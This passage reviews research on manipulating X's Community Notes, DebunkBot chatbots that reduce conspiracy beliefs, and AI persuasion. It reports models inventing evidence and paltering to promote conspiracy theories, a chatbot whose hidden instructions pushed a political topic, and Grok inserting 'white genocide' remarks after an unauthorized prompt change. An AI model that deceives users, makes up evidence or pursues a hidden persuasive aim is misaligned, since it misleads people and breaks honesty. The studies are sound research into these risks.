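X publishes the algorithm's code and the rating data so that anyone can audit them. Outsiders can't observe X's internal model, so Andreou and Sirivianos estimated the notes' scores and tested their estimates against X's decisions. When they compared a published note with one that raters had rejected, the published note had the higher estimated score 99.3% of the time.

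However, X keeps only the latest version of the data online, and the file that Andreou and Sirivianos used for their main analysis is no longer available. A small minority of raters gave most of the ratings, and the data can't show whether these raters resemble X's other users or whether they hold the views their ratings suggest.

This matters because people can fake disagreement. Someone could rate like a member of the opposing camp for a while, then approve notes that favour their own side. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) describes safeguards at X, including a check for groups of accounts that rate alike. But in tests of the core algorithm on past data, it found that fewer than ten strategic ratings could push up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold. Even a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score, which is roughly the height, at viewpoint zero, of a line through the ratings.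 A hostile vote from one extreme can tilt the line so that its height at zero rises. X has since added defences against such attacks.

It may be easier to suppress a note than to promote one. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated 5% to 20% of raters could block helpful notes they had targeted. The news outlet Indicator found signs that a group of users worked together during the 2024 UK election to remove notes from Conservative Party accounts. Notes disappeared from 84 posts at a higher rate than usual, but Indicator could not establish who was responsible.

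The Columbia Journalism Review described another case, in which a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote against a note that had already appeared. The note lost its "helpful" status about a day later. Public rating data can reveal a sudden run of hostile votes like this, but not whether the voters came from the channel or decided on their own.

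## DebunkBot: giving conspiracy believers evidence against their own reasons

A Community Note gives every reader of a post the same correction, although people can believe the same false claim for different reasons. DebunkBot is a chatbot that asks for a person's own reasons and answers them with evidence. It tries to make one person's belief more accurate, rather than bring two sides together or write a text they could both endorse. This makes it a fairly direct test of whether people who seem to have stopped updating can still respond to evidence.

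### The 2024 experiments

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, introduced the procedure, which later studies have mostly kept:

1. The participant describes a conspiracy theory they find credible and the evidence that convinced them.
2. A language model condenses this into one sentence. The participant rates their confidence in it from 0 to 100.
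3. The participant has three rounds of conversation with the language model GPT-4 Turbo, lasting about eight minutes. The model receives their reasons and their rating, with instructions to persuade them that the theory is false. A control group talks to the model about something else, such as whether they prefer cats or dogs.
4. The participant rates the same sentence again.

The analysis covered people whose belief started at 50 or above. Their belief fell by 16.8 points more than the control group's in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second. News stories usually quote a fall of about 20%, which is relative to the starting level, so someone who started at 80 would typically end at about 64. It does not mean that a fifth of believers gave up their theory. When the researchers contacted people from the first experiment again after ten days and two months, the effect had not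 significantly faded.

A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. But a chatbot told to argue against any conspiracy theory might also talk people out of true ones. About 1% of participants, only a couple of dozen people, named a real conspiracy, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments. Their belief did not fall on average, but the confidence interval ran from a 39-point fall to a 52-point rise, so this is weak evidence that the chatbot doesn't reduce belief in real conspiracies.

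Bittel reports in *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble* that the effect was four to five times larger than the team had expected, so they rechecked their data. They missed some errors, which Phelan describes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, published by Science in June 2026. The researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added spurious rows to the public data. Costello, Pennycook and Rand's corrected dataset, posted that September, has 2,044 people in the main analysis instead of 2,190, and its summary still gives a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. Brendan Nyhan and his students have also reproduced the result in two experiments of their own, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The effect therefore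 looks secure, even if some of the exact figures from 2024 change.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

The 2024 experiments could not show why the conversations worked. The evidence might have persuaded people, but they might also have trusted a machine that seemed neutral, responded to its politeness, or given in to the amount of text. *Just the Facts* (Costello and colleagues, November 2026) tested these explanations in two experiments. The first, with 1,290 people and GPT-4, compared the standard conversation with seven variants that each changed one feature. The second, with 903 people and GPT-5.2, compared the standard conversation with a single message from the AI and with an unrelated chat.

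| Version | Average fall in belief (points) | Ended below 50, of those who started above it |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | |
| Standard conversation | 10.9 | 16.5% |
| AI may not use facts or reasoning | 3.8 | 5.7% |
| AI has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 | 17.5% |
| AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 | 19.5% |
| Instructions present the chat as a debate | 11.9 | 15.0% |
| Instructions warn that the AI will try to persuade | 9.1 | 14.8% |
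| Rated sentence leaves out the person's evidence | 13.3 | 19.0% |
| Person rates the belief before giving detailed evidence | 10.3 | 20.3% |
| **Second experiment** | | |
| Standard conversation | 14.6 | 23.1% |
| Single message | 11.8 | 16.8% |
| Unrelated chat (control) | 1.4 | 1.5% |

Only the ban on facts and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. The AI still had to say that the theory was false, but it used analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking people to think of the victims and first responders of 9/11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. In the second experiment, belief fell by 1.4 points even after people chatted about something unrelated, so perhaps only two or three points of the 3.8-point drop came from persuasion.

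The AI told only to inform people was much less friendly than the standard one, but this did not measurably reduce its effect. Its instructions still told it to explain which claims were true or false and what this meant for the theory as a whole. The result shows that the AI can change people's minds without being told to persuade them, but it does not show that facts without a verdict would do the same.

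The single message also produced about 79% of the full conversation's effect, calculated as (11.8 − 1.4) / (14.6 − 1.4) to subtract the control group's fall from both figures. The uncertainty range is 58% to 101%, so the back-and-forth may or may not add to the effect.

The last two variants in the first experiment checked the measurement. If people had conceded only that a particular piece of evidence was wrong, their ratings should have fallen less when the sentence left that evidence out, but they did not fall less.

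These comparisons could reliably detect only large differences, of about six or seven points. They make it unlikely that friendliness, length or apparent neutrality accounts for most of the effect, but any of them could contribute a few points.

Participants' explanations fit the experimental result. Those who lowered their ratings mostly credited the AI's facts and logic, while the others often complained of too little depth or evidence, or thought the AI was biased. PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* describes a meta-analysis by Stasielowicz, which similarly found that messages examining a theory's dates, timelines and numbers worked better than general encouragement to be sceptical.

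### When there are few facts to give

The ban also covered reasoning, so the effect may not depend on facts alone. Breaking news offers a way to separate the two, because little evidence is available. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran one experiment in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024, and another after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They analysed 472 people in the first and 1,042 in the second, all of whom held conspiracy beliefs about the event.

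Belief in conspiracy theories about the Trump shooting fell by 7.0 points more than in the control group, and belief in those about Kirk's death fell by 7.5 points more. Almost nothing was known about the Trump gunman's motives, so the AI relied less on facts and more on pointing out how little anyone knew, recommending credible sources and asking what would count as evidence. Good reasoning can apparently reduce belief even when facts are scarce, though the effect was smaller than for older theories.

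Other participants read a list of 15 checked facts about the event, which lowered their belief by only about one point more than an unrelated chat did. In a different experiment, a single message that answered a person's own reasons reduced belief in older theories far more than this general list reduced belief in new ones. Comparing different experiments is risky, but the difference suggests that tailoring the evidence matters more than discussing it.

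In 34 conversations in the second study, the AI also wrongly claimed that Kirk had not been murdered, presumably because its training data ended before the shooting. An error this serious could give a suspicious person a good reason to distrust the AI.

### Confidence, importance and open-mindedness

In *Just the Facts*, people started out fairly sure of their theories, rating their belief at about 81 on average. Belief fell at every starting level, including among the most confident fifth. In the second experiment, belief fell 9.8 points more than in the control group among people who rated the theory as very or extremely important to their view of the world, and 14.7 points more among everyone else. This difference could be due to chance, but the 2024 study also found a smaller effect for more important beliefs, down to 5.8 points at the top of the scale.

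The conversation also lowered belief among people who said that most or all of those close to them shared it, by 7.3 points relative to the control group. These results are hard to explain if people hold conspiracy theories purely out of loyalty or psychological need.

People who scored lower on open-minded thinking, a willingness to revise beliefs in response to evidence, changed their beliefs less. The effect was about 3.7 points smaller for each standard deviation drop in score, though even people one standard deviation below average moved by about 12 points. This finding comes from a new analysis of the 2024 data. Participants answered the open-mindedness questions about 12 days after the conversation, so some may have described themselves as open-minded because they had changed their minds.

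The effect was also about 3.5 points smaller for each standard deviation increase in how weak people thought the counterarguments they had heard before were, although the evidence for this is thin. How many counterarguments people remembered hearing made no detectable difference. That is hard to explain if believers have simply never met the other side's case, because those who had often argued about their theory should have had less to learn. Costello and colleagues suggest that people need the right counterevidence rather than more of it. This is plausible, since few friends or relatives could answer every claim in detail. But the researchers didn't measure whether the AI's arguments were new to participants.

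### How much updating is this?

Most people still believed their theory afterwards, as the last column of the table shows, and many were no less confident in it. In the first experiment, excluding the no-facts version, 474 of the 1,058 people who explained their reaction to the AI (45%) had not lowered their rating.

Odds give another way to judge the size of the change. In the first experiment, average belief fell from 80.5% before the standard conversation to 69.6% after it. A person whose belief changed by that amount would go from odds of about 4.1 to 1 to 2.3 to 1, treating everything the AI told them as only 1.8 times as likely if the theory is false as if it is true. To that person, the whole conversation was weaker evidence than one of the four-to-one reports in the example of Ann and Ben. The real evidence against a theory such as a faked moon landing is far stronger.

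Distrust may explain part of this caution. Across three experiments, the effect was about 11 points among people one standard deviation below average in trust in AI, and about 17 points among those one standard deviation above. As with Ann, people who doubt the source have reason to discount what it tells them. The low-trust group's beliefs still shifted a good deal, perhaps because they could judge some of the arguments for themselves.

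Comparing the effect in SDs with results from studies of whole populations would overrate it. In the second experiment, the standard conversation and control groups differed by about 13 points, or 0.88 SD. But the analysis excluded anyone who started below 50, so the initial ratings had an SD of only about 15. In a sample with an SD of 25, the same 13 points would be about 0.5 SD, which is still large for a brief conversation.

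### Elections, antisemitism and health

Beliefs about stolen elections are a harder test, because they can express loyalty to a party. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of election fraud. Before the 2024 US presidential election, an AI answered the specific claims each person made about the 2020 election. Confidence in those claims fell more after these conversations than after an unrelated chat or a plain statement that the claim was wrong. Tailoring the arguments to people's values worked no better than tailoring the information.

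*Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports that a large amount of accurate, balanced information also raised Republicans' confidence in US elections, and the increase lasted. Earlier fact-based attempts had failed, perhaps because they gave people too little information rather than the wrong kind of treatment.

The approach also worked on antisemitic conspiracy theories, which have survived for centuries and are closely tied to prejudice. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested it on 1,224 US adults using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Belief fell by 13.1 points more than in a control group, and by 9.3 points more than among people who only read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. It fell less among those who believed most strongly in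 antisemitic conspiracy theories in general.

The effect was less durable than in the 2024 study. Average belief in the treated group fell from 82.3 before the conversation to 67.4 straight after, then rose to 70.3 about a month later. The control group's belief also drifted down over the month, as we'd expect from regression to the mean. Allowing for this, Rabb and colleagues estimate that only about 49% of the original change was still detectable.

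Correcting the belief did not make people more favourable to Jews on average. But among the 266 who started out unfavourable, favourability rose by 7.3 points relative to the control group. A month later, the difference for this subgroup was no longer significant in a simple comparison with the control group, though the sample may have been too small to detect one.

The debunking AI also failed in a follow-up to the Kirk experiment. When asked about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan, participants who had talked with the AI were no less inclined to suspect a conspiracy. In an earlier follow-up, however, people who had discussed the first attempt on Trump's life were less suspicious about the second. Debunking one theory may have some effect on belief in the next, but that effect is unreliable.

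Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that conversations with the AI also worked when people thought they were talking to a human expert. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), a separate team from Radboud University and the University of Erfurt, concluded in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots succeed despite people knowing they are talking to an AI, rather than because of it. Their study and Nyhan's replications are particularly valuable because most of the other evidence comes from one group of collaborators.

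### Paid volunteers and questions with answers

The participants in *Just the Facts* were US adults who took online surveys for money. They were better educated and less religious than the country as a whole. They did not know in advance that the study was about conspiracy theories, and few left once they found out, so the sample wasn't limited to people who wanted their theories challenged. But payment kept people in the conversation. Outside a study, people who are tired of being corrected can leave, and the most committed believers may never start a conversation.

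Conspiracy theories also have clearer answers than most political disputes. If someone thinks the moon landing was fake because the flag seemed to wave, the AI can explain that a rod along the top edge held the flag out. Disputes about immigration or the death penalty are partly about values, which facts like this can't settle. DebunkBot could correct false claims in these debates, but the evidence about favourability to Jews suggests that this often won't narrow the disagreement.

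### Telling people what the AI is trying to do

Before the standard conversation, participants read that the AI was neutral and non-judgmental, although it had instructions to change their minds. This was a mild form of covert persuasion, an attempt to move someone's view in a chosen direction without telling them. In the open version, participants also read that the AI would try to persuade them that their belief was false. Belief still fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard version.

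The best estimate here is that disclosing the purpose reduces the effect by about a sixth, which is a poor reason to deceive people. This matters to anyone who runs a debunking campaign or an AI mediator, because they may want to hide its purpose to keep people from being on their guard. If secrecy doubled the effect, they would have to choose between being honest and making people's beliefs more accurate.

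The estimate is imprecise, however. The 95% interval runs from 6.1 points less persuasion to 2.5 points more, so the warning might have removed more than half the effect, although Costello and colleagues put the chance of that at only about 3%. The contrast between the groups was also weaker than it sounds. People who read the warning were still told that the AI was neutral, and those who didn't read it could soon work out the AI's aim, because it began arguing against them in its first message. The experiment therefore compared being warned early with finding out quickly, and doesn't show what a persuader might gain by hiding its aim throughout.

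Some disclosures probably put people off more than others. *Just the Facts* told people which belief the AI would challenge, but did not describe the AI as favouring a rival political party. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that messages about an AI's political bias made people rate it as less persuasive (by 0.31 SD for the stronger message) and made them less willing to repeat the exercise. An openly partisan debunker might therefore lose much of its audience. In *Just the Facts*, the warning hardly affected the dropout rate (3.6% with it, 3.5% without), but these people had already started a paid survey.

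If a warning barely weakens persuasion, it also offers little protection against a persuader who is wrong. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that the same method can promote conspiracy theories. Disclosure lets people refuse the conversation or check the AI's claims, but those who carry on without checking will probably be almost as easy to persuade as they would have been without it.

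## When the same persuasion promotes false beliefs

DebunkBot works mainly by giving people evidence, as the no-facts version in *Just the Facts* showed, but people can rarely check during a conversation whether that evidence is true. To find out how much this matters, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had the same kind of chatbot argue for conspiracy theories as well as against them. Across four experiments, 3,996 US adults named a theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. Each then talked to an AI randomly assigned to argue that the theory was true or that it was false. The AI was allowed to invent evidence in all but the third experiment.

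Everyone in the experiments started out unsure, so their beliefs could move either way, and the people who heard each side were similar. The experiments show how an AI could push an unsure person toward a false belief, but not what it would do to a committed believer or sceptic.

### Persuasion in both directions

The table shows the average change in belief, in points, and how many of the AI's supporting claims were false when it promoted a theory. A separate AI with web access checked the claims.

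| Model | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| Experiment 2: standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| Experiment 3: GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Experiment 4: Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Experiment 4: Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
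| Experiment 4: Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

In the first two experiments, the AI was about as good at promoting a theory as at debunking it. OpenAI's standard safeguards made little difference, since the ordinary GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied made-up evidence. In the fourth experiment, some models were better at promoting theories and others at debunking them.

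*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a quiz. Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised people's scores more than paid human persuaders did when it argued for right answers, and lowered them more when it argued for wrong ones.

In the first two experiments, people also rated the misleading AI's arguments as stronger, more informative and more collaborative than the debunking AI's, and they thought it no more biased. In the first experiment, their trust in AI rose more after talking to the misleading AI. This may be because they had chosen theories they found partly plausible, so the debunking AI had to contradict them while the misleading AI agreed. A company that judged its chatbot by users' ratings would not see that it was misleading them.

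### Where the truth had an advantage

Debunking produced more large changes than promotion did. In the first experiment, 16% of people who talked to the debunking AI moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who talked to the promoting one. Part of this gap may come from the 0-to-100 scale, since only people who started at 60 or below could rise by 40 points, while anyone who started at 40 or above could fall by that much. The average starting belief was 55, so more people probably had room for a large fall than for a large rise.

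Corrections also worked. After the promoting conversations, the researchers told people that the AI might have lied to them, and a fresh copy of GPT-4o rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. The participant who had become 99% sure about the aircraft ended at 10%. But someone misled outside a study is unlikely to get a correction like this, which came within minutes from researchers who admitted the deception and an AI that had the whole transcript.

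Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments cut its ability to promote theories by about two-thirds and hardly affected its debunking. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't try to, often because it ended up arguing against the theory once it began laying out accurate facts. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was still 64% as large as without the instruction. The exact size of the reduction is uncertain because the samples were recruited separately and the people in the third experiment were about 11 years younger on average.

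GPT-5.2, the remaining model in the fourth experiment, behaved like this without any such instruction. It had the same permission to lie as the others, but it promoted the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was supposed to, argued against it in 63% and refused in 16%. As a result, people in the group it was meant to mislead became 14 points less convinced of their theory. So a developer can build a capable model that mostly won't promote conspiracy theories on request, although Anthropic, Google and xAI had not done so with the models tested.

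Participants in the fourth experiment also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Debunking reduced the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory by 24 percentage points. Promotion by Claude or Grok increased it by about 9 points, which could be chance, and promotion by Gemini made no detectable difference. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe. That would slow the spread of false claims, but it could also hide changes in private beliefs from someone watching social media.

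An AI's advantage when arguing for the truth rather than against it may be larger with people who are confident in their answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) pools several experiments in which an AI disagreed with a person's answer. The AI was persuasive 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 71% of the time when it argued against it. The estimated advantage was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident and 17 points for those who were 90% confident. This finding is tentative because other analyses of the same experiments gave mixed results. If it holds up, it could help explain why the unsure people in the conspiracy experiments moved about equally in both directions, and it would be encouraging for efforts to correct entrenched beliefs.

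### How true facts can mislead

An AI can promote a false belief without saying anything false. In the first two experiments, belief still rose by about 11 points in the most accurate quarter of the conversations where the AI promoted a false belief. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression.

For example, someone could use only true statements to argue that NASA faked the moon landings: the photographs show no stars, NASA lost the original tapes of the first moonwalk, and the United States was desperate to beat the Soviet Union. But the camera exposures were too short to capture stars, copies of the broadcast survive, and the Soviet Union, which had every reason to expose a fraud, never did.

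The odds arithmetic shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose ten independent facts bear on a theory. Three are twice as likely if the theory is true as if it is false, and seven are twice as likely if it is false. Someone who starts at 50% and hears all ten should multiply their odds by 2³ × (1/2)⁷ = 1/16, and end at about 6%. Someone who hears only the three favourable facts, and takes them at face value, multiplies their odds by 8 and ends at 89%, even though a fact-checker would find no errors in what they were told.

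The listener mistakenly treats the three facts as a fair sample. An advocate looking for supporting facts would have found three whether or not the theory was true, so hearing them should barely change the odds. Ann used the same reasoning when she discounted denials from a source that would deny anything. But listeners can reason this way only if they realise they are talking to an advocate, and people thought the promoting AI was about as unbiased as the debunking one.

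### More claims, more errors

Persuasive AI systems also tend to make more false claims, even when nobody asks them to lie. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 language models could persuade 76,977 UK adults on 707 political issues. Instructing a model to give facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive (10.6 points versus 8.3). Giving it information about the person added less than a point, although every model could still respond to what people said. Reframing the issue in terms of people's moral values worked less well than the basic instruction. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

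The models' claims were 81% accurate, but the settings that produced the most claims also tended to have higher error rates. When instructed to give facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other strategies it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. The fact-heavy version therefore gave people about twice as many true claims and more than four times as many false ones. Perhaps a model runs out of accurate claims when it has to keep producing facts.

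The errors seem to be a side effect of this approach rather than the reason it works. Telling one model to make up information didn't make it more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. The later conspiracy experiments also suggest that making more false claims doesn't necessarily make a model more persuasive, since Gemini made a much higher proportion of them than Claude but was less effective at promoting the theories.

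If so, an honest persuader may lose little by being accurate. But a developer who trains only for persuasion can make a model less accurate without intending to. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose replies for two open-source models. The two models became 2.3 points more persuasive, but the share of their claims that were accurate fell by 2.2 percentage points.

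### Can human experts compete?

Even skilled human opponents may struggle to expose a misleading AI, because AI can be more persuasive than they are. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the issues and spent about eight hours on paid research. In text conversations about UK policy, the debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points relative to an unrelated chat, and the AI moved them by about 13. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate to Save the Children.

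Debaters who came back for about eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI, did not significantly improve. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write at human speed and length, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were also very bad at spotting errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

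When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Hidden persuasion during everyday chatbot use had little effect, according to *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). The risk is probably greatest when people sit down for a long conversation about a disputed issue, as they do in AI-mediated deliberation.

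### Letting two AIs argue

If human opponents can't keep up, another AI might be able to supply the seven facts that a paltering AI leaves out. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this on 68 people in the US, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The sceptics believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. Participants judged whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks.

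In debate sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the participant could question either one. In adviser sessions, a single copy argued for an answer the researchers assigned at random, so the answer was wrong about half the time. The AIs could cite both reliable and unreliable sources, but participants couldn't read those sources themselves. The table shows how often participants judged a claim correctly.

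| | Before debate | After debate | Before adviser | After adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| Everyone | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate made both groups about 7 points more accurate. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that mainstream participants ended up 15.2 points more accurate with debate than with an adviser, while sceptics ended up only 4.7 points more accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was larger for mainstream participants because the adviser made them less accurate.

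Accuracy also depended heavily on whether the adviser was right, which the averages don't show. When the published results for each case are combined, an adviser who argued for the right answer raised accuracy from 62% to 84%, and one who argued for the wrong answer lowered it from 61% to 37%. Accuracy after a debate was 70%. If people always responded this way, a single adviser would do better than a debate as long as it was right more than about 70% of the time. Debate is therefore useful when nobody knows whether to trust the adviser, but it reduces accuracy when the adviser is reliable. DebunkBot's claims were almost all true in the 2024 study, so adding a second AI to argue that the moon landings were fake would probably have left people less accurate.

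Debate was also least useful for people who were sure of a wrong answer. It corrected 62% of wrong answers held with low confidence, but only 33% of those held with more than 70% confidence. The single adviser corrected 42% of those high-confidence errors, although its advantage over debate could be due to chance.

There are other reasons to be cautious about applying this experiment to entrenched beliefs. The sceptics started out almost as accurate as the mainstream group, so most of the claims can't have depended heavily on the beliefs that divided them. A sceptic could learn something about cloth masks and still reject vaccines. The comparison between debate and adviser was also confounded, because everyone who judged debates had already done adviser sessions, and the researchers had picked 51 of the 68 for this stage partly because they engaged thoughtfully.

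Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, avoided this problem by giving each person only one session. Their experiments involved 507 people and ten unfamiliar topics in science and technology. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58%, while accuracy with a single adviser stayed at about 50%. Guessing would produce 50%, so 58% is not much better than chance. The debate group also started below 50%, so some of its improvement might have happened if people had answered again without reading a debate.

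Combining people's judgments helped more. When Carro and colleagues took a vote among people who had read a debate, giving more weight to confident people, the groups were right 65% of the time. Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer didn't help further. Replacing the human judges with AI gave mixed results, and making panels of AI judges reach a consensus lowered their accuracy, which again shows that judges can agree on an answer without it being right.

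Two copies of the same model may not be evenly matched in a debate. On subjective questions, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that AI debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the side they favoured. A debate about immigration could therefore give one side an advantage even if both sides got the same number of words.

### Who decides what is true?

Checking an AI's individual claims would catch invented evidence but not paltering, which is misleading people with true statements. To prevent both, a developer would also have to make the AI consider whether its conclusion would still hold given the facts it had left out. GPT-5.2's behaviour suggests that this is at least partly achievable. The rule would also have to apply to the people who deploy a model, because the other models in that experiment mostly followed their instructions, including instructions to lie.

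Even then, someone who wanted to mislead people could use a different model. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open-source model at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o by training a second model to choose its replies. Safeguards at the big AI companies can't prevent that, so corrections and opposing arguments would still be needed.

All these safeguards are easier to design when the correct answers are known. Rahman and colleagues used claims that experts had checked against journal articles. In the conspiracy experiments, the fact-checking AI rated 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true. But the theories people named included the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, on which US intelligence agencies have reached different conclusions. When an AI is instructed to be accurate, its developer in practice decides how it treats that idea by choosing how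 to train it and which sources it relies on.

A reasonable rule would be for an AI to argue for a conclusion only when the evidence is strong and experts largely agree. On other questions, it could set out what each side relies on and how confident each is, or two AIs could argue opposing sides. Someone must still decide which questions are settled, and a company that profits from the system shouldn't make that decision alone. The company could publish its list of settled questions, with reasons, and let outside experts challenge it. People who distrust those experts may still reject the list.

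## Eight weeks of hidden persuasion by a chatbot

In the persuasion experiments so far, people discussed the topic on which the AI was trying to change their minds. Someone who wanted to shift opinion through an everyday chatbot would first have to get the topic into the conversation. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, did this clumsily in May 2025. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who asked about a baseball player's salary and got a reply about "white genocide" in South Africa.

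xAI said that an employee had changed Grok's instructions without authorization, according to a May 2025 report by the Associated Press. The replies stopped within hours. xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions and monitor it around the clock, SpaceDaily reported.

A subtler attempt at covert persuasion might go unnoticed for much longer. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much such an attempt could achieve.

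### An assistant with a hidden aim

Velez and colleagues built their own assistant, with features such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. People who already had a chatbot could import their preferences. Participants used the assistant for four weeks before the experiment began, so that it would be as familiar as a commercial product.

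The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks, and paid them for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. For 1,422 of them, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the person's view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions. Another 1,106 used the ordinary assistant. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary assistant, but at the end had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI.

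The assistant had hidden instructions to raise UBI only where it fitted naturally, at most once per conversation and in a sentence or two. For example, an opponent of UBI who asked how automation could affect warehouse jobs might get a useful answer that ended with the point that a regular payment would give people time to retrain. Velez and colleagues chose UBI partly because it should be an easy topic for persuasion. Few Americans have firm views on it, and the assistant can bring it up naturally in conversations about work or money.

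| Difference from the control group | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to UBI | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same, on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Yes-or-no version: $1,500 a month for every adult | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| "Trying to persuade me" | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |
| "Felt biased" | 0.12 SD | 1.28 SD |

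The 95% interval for the covert effect runs from about zero to 0.07 SD, so even its upper end is a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the covert effect was growing.

But the tenfold difference probably exaggerates the gap in lasting influence. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, whereas many people in the covert group had last read an argument about UBI days or weeks earlier. A second survey, planned for four weeks later, would have shown how much of the 0.36 SD effect lasted, but they cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

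### How often the message got through

The 0.034 figure is an intent-to-treat estimate. It compares everyone assigned to the covert group with everyone who wasn't, including people whose assistant never mentioned UBI. This keeps the comparison fair, because people who ask a chatbot about jobs and money may differ from those who ask about recipes. It also answers a practical question, namely what a company would gain by changing the instructions for all its users. But it understates the effect of actually reading the argument. If people who never read it don't change their views,

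intent-to-treat effect = share of people reached × average effect on those people

Velez and colleagues had expected to reach nearly everyone, but after five weeks UBI had come up for only a third of the covert group. For all three groups, they then put an economics story at the top of each user's daily news digest and added suggested questions about the economy to the home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had encountered at least one mention of UBI, but the assistant had raised it in only about 3.4% of their conversations.

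Some of those mentions didn't argue for the intended side. Among people who finished the study, the hidden instructions raised the share who had read the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the 0.034 SD effect by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 SD on the people the argument reached.

Low exposure therefore explains only part of the result. If everyone reached had moved as far as people did in the open conversation, the intent-to-treat effect would have been about 0.18 SD. The remarks themselves must also have been weak, which isn't surprising given how short they were. The sentences that named UBI totalled about 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Reading more remarks didn't seem to help. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings read more than twice as many arguments as the third with the fewest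 openings, but their views moved no further.

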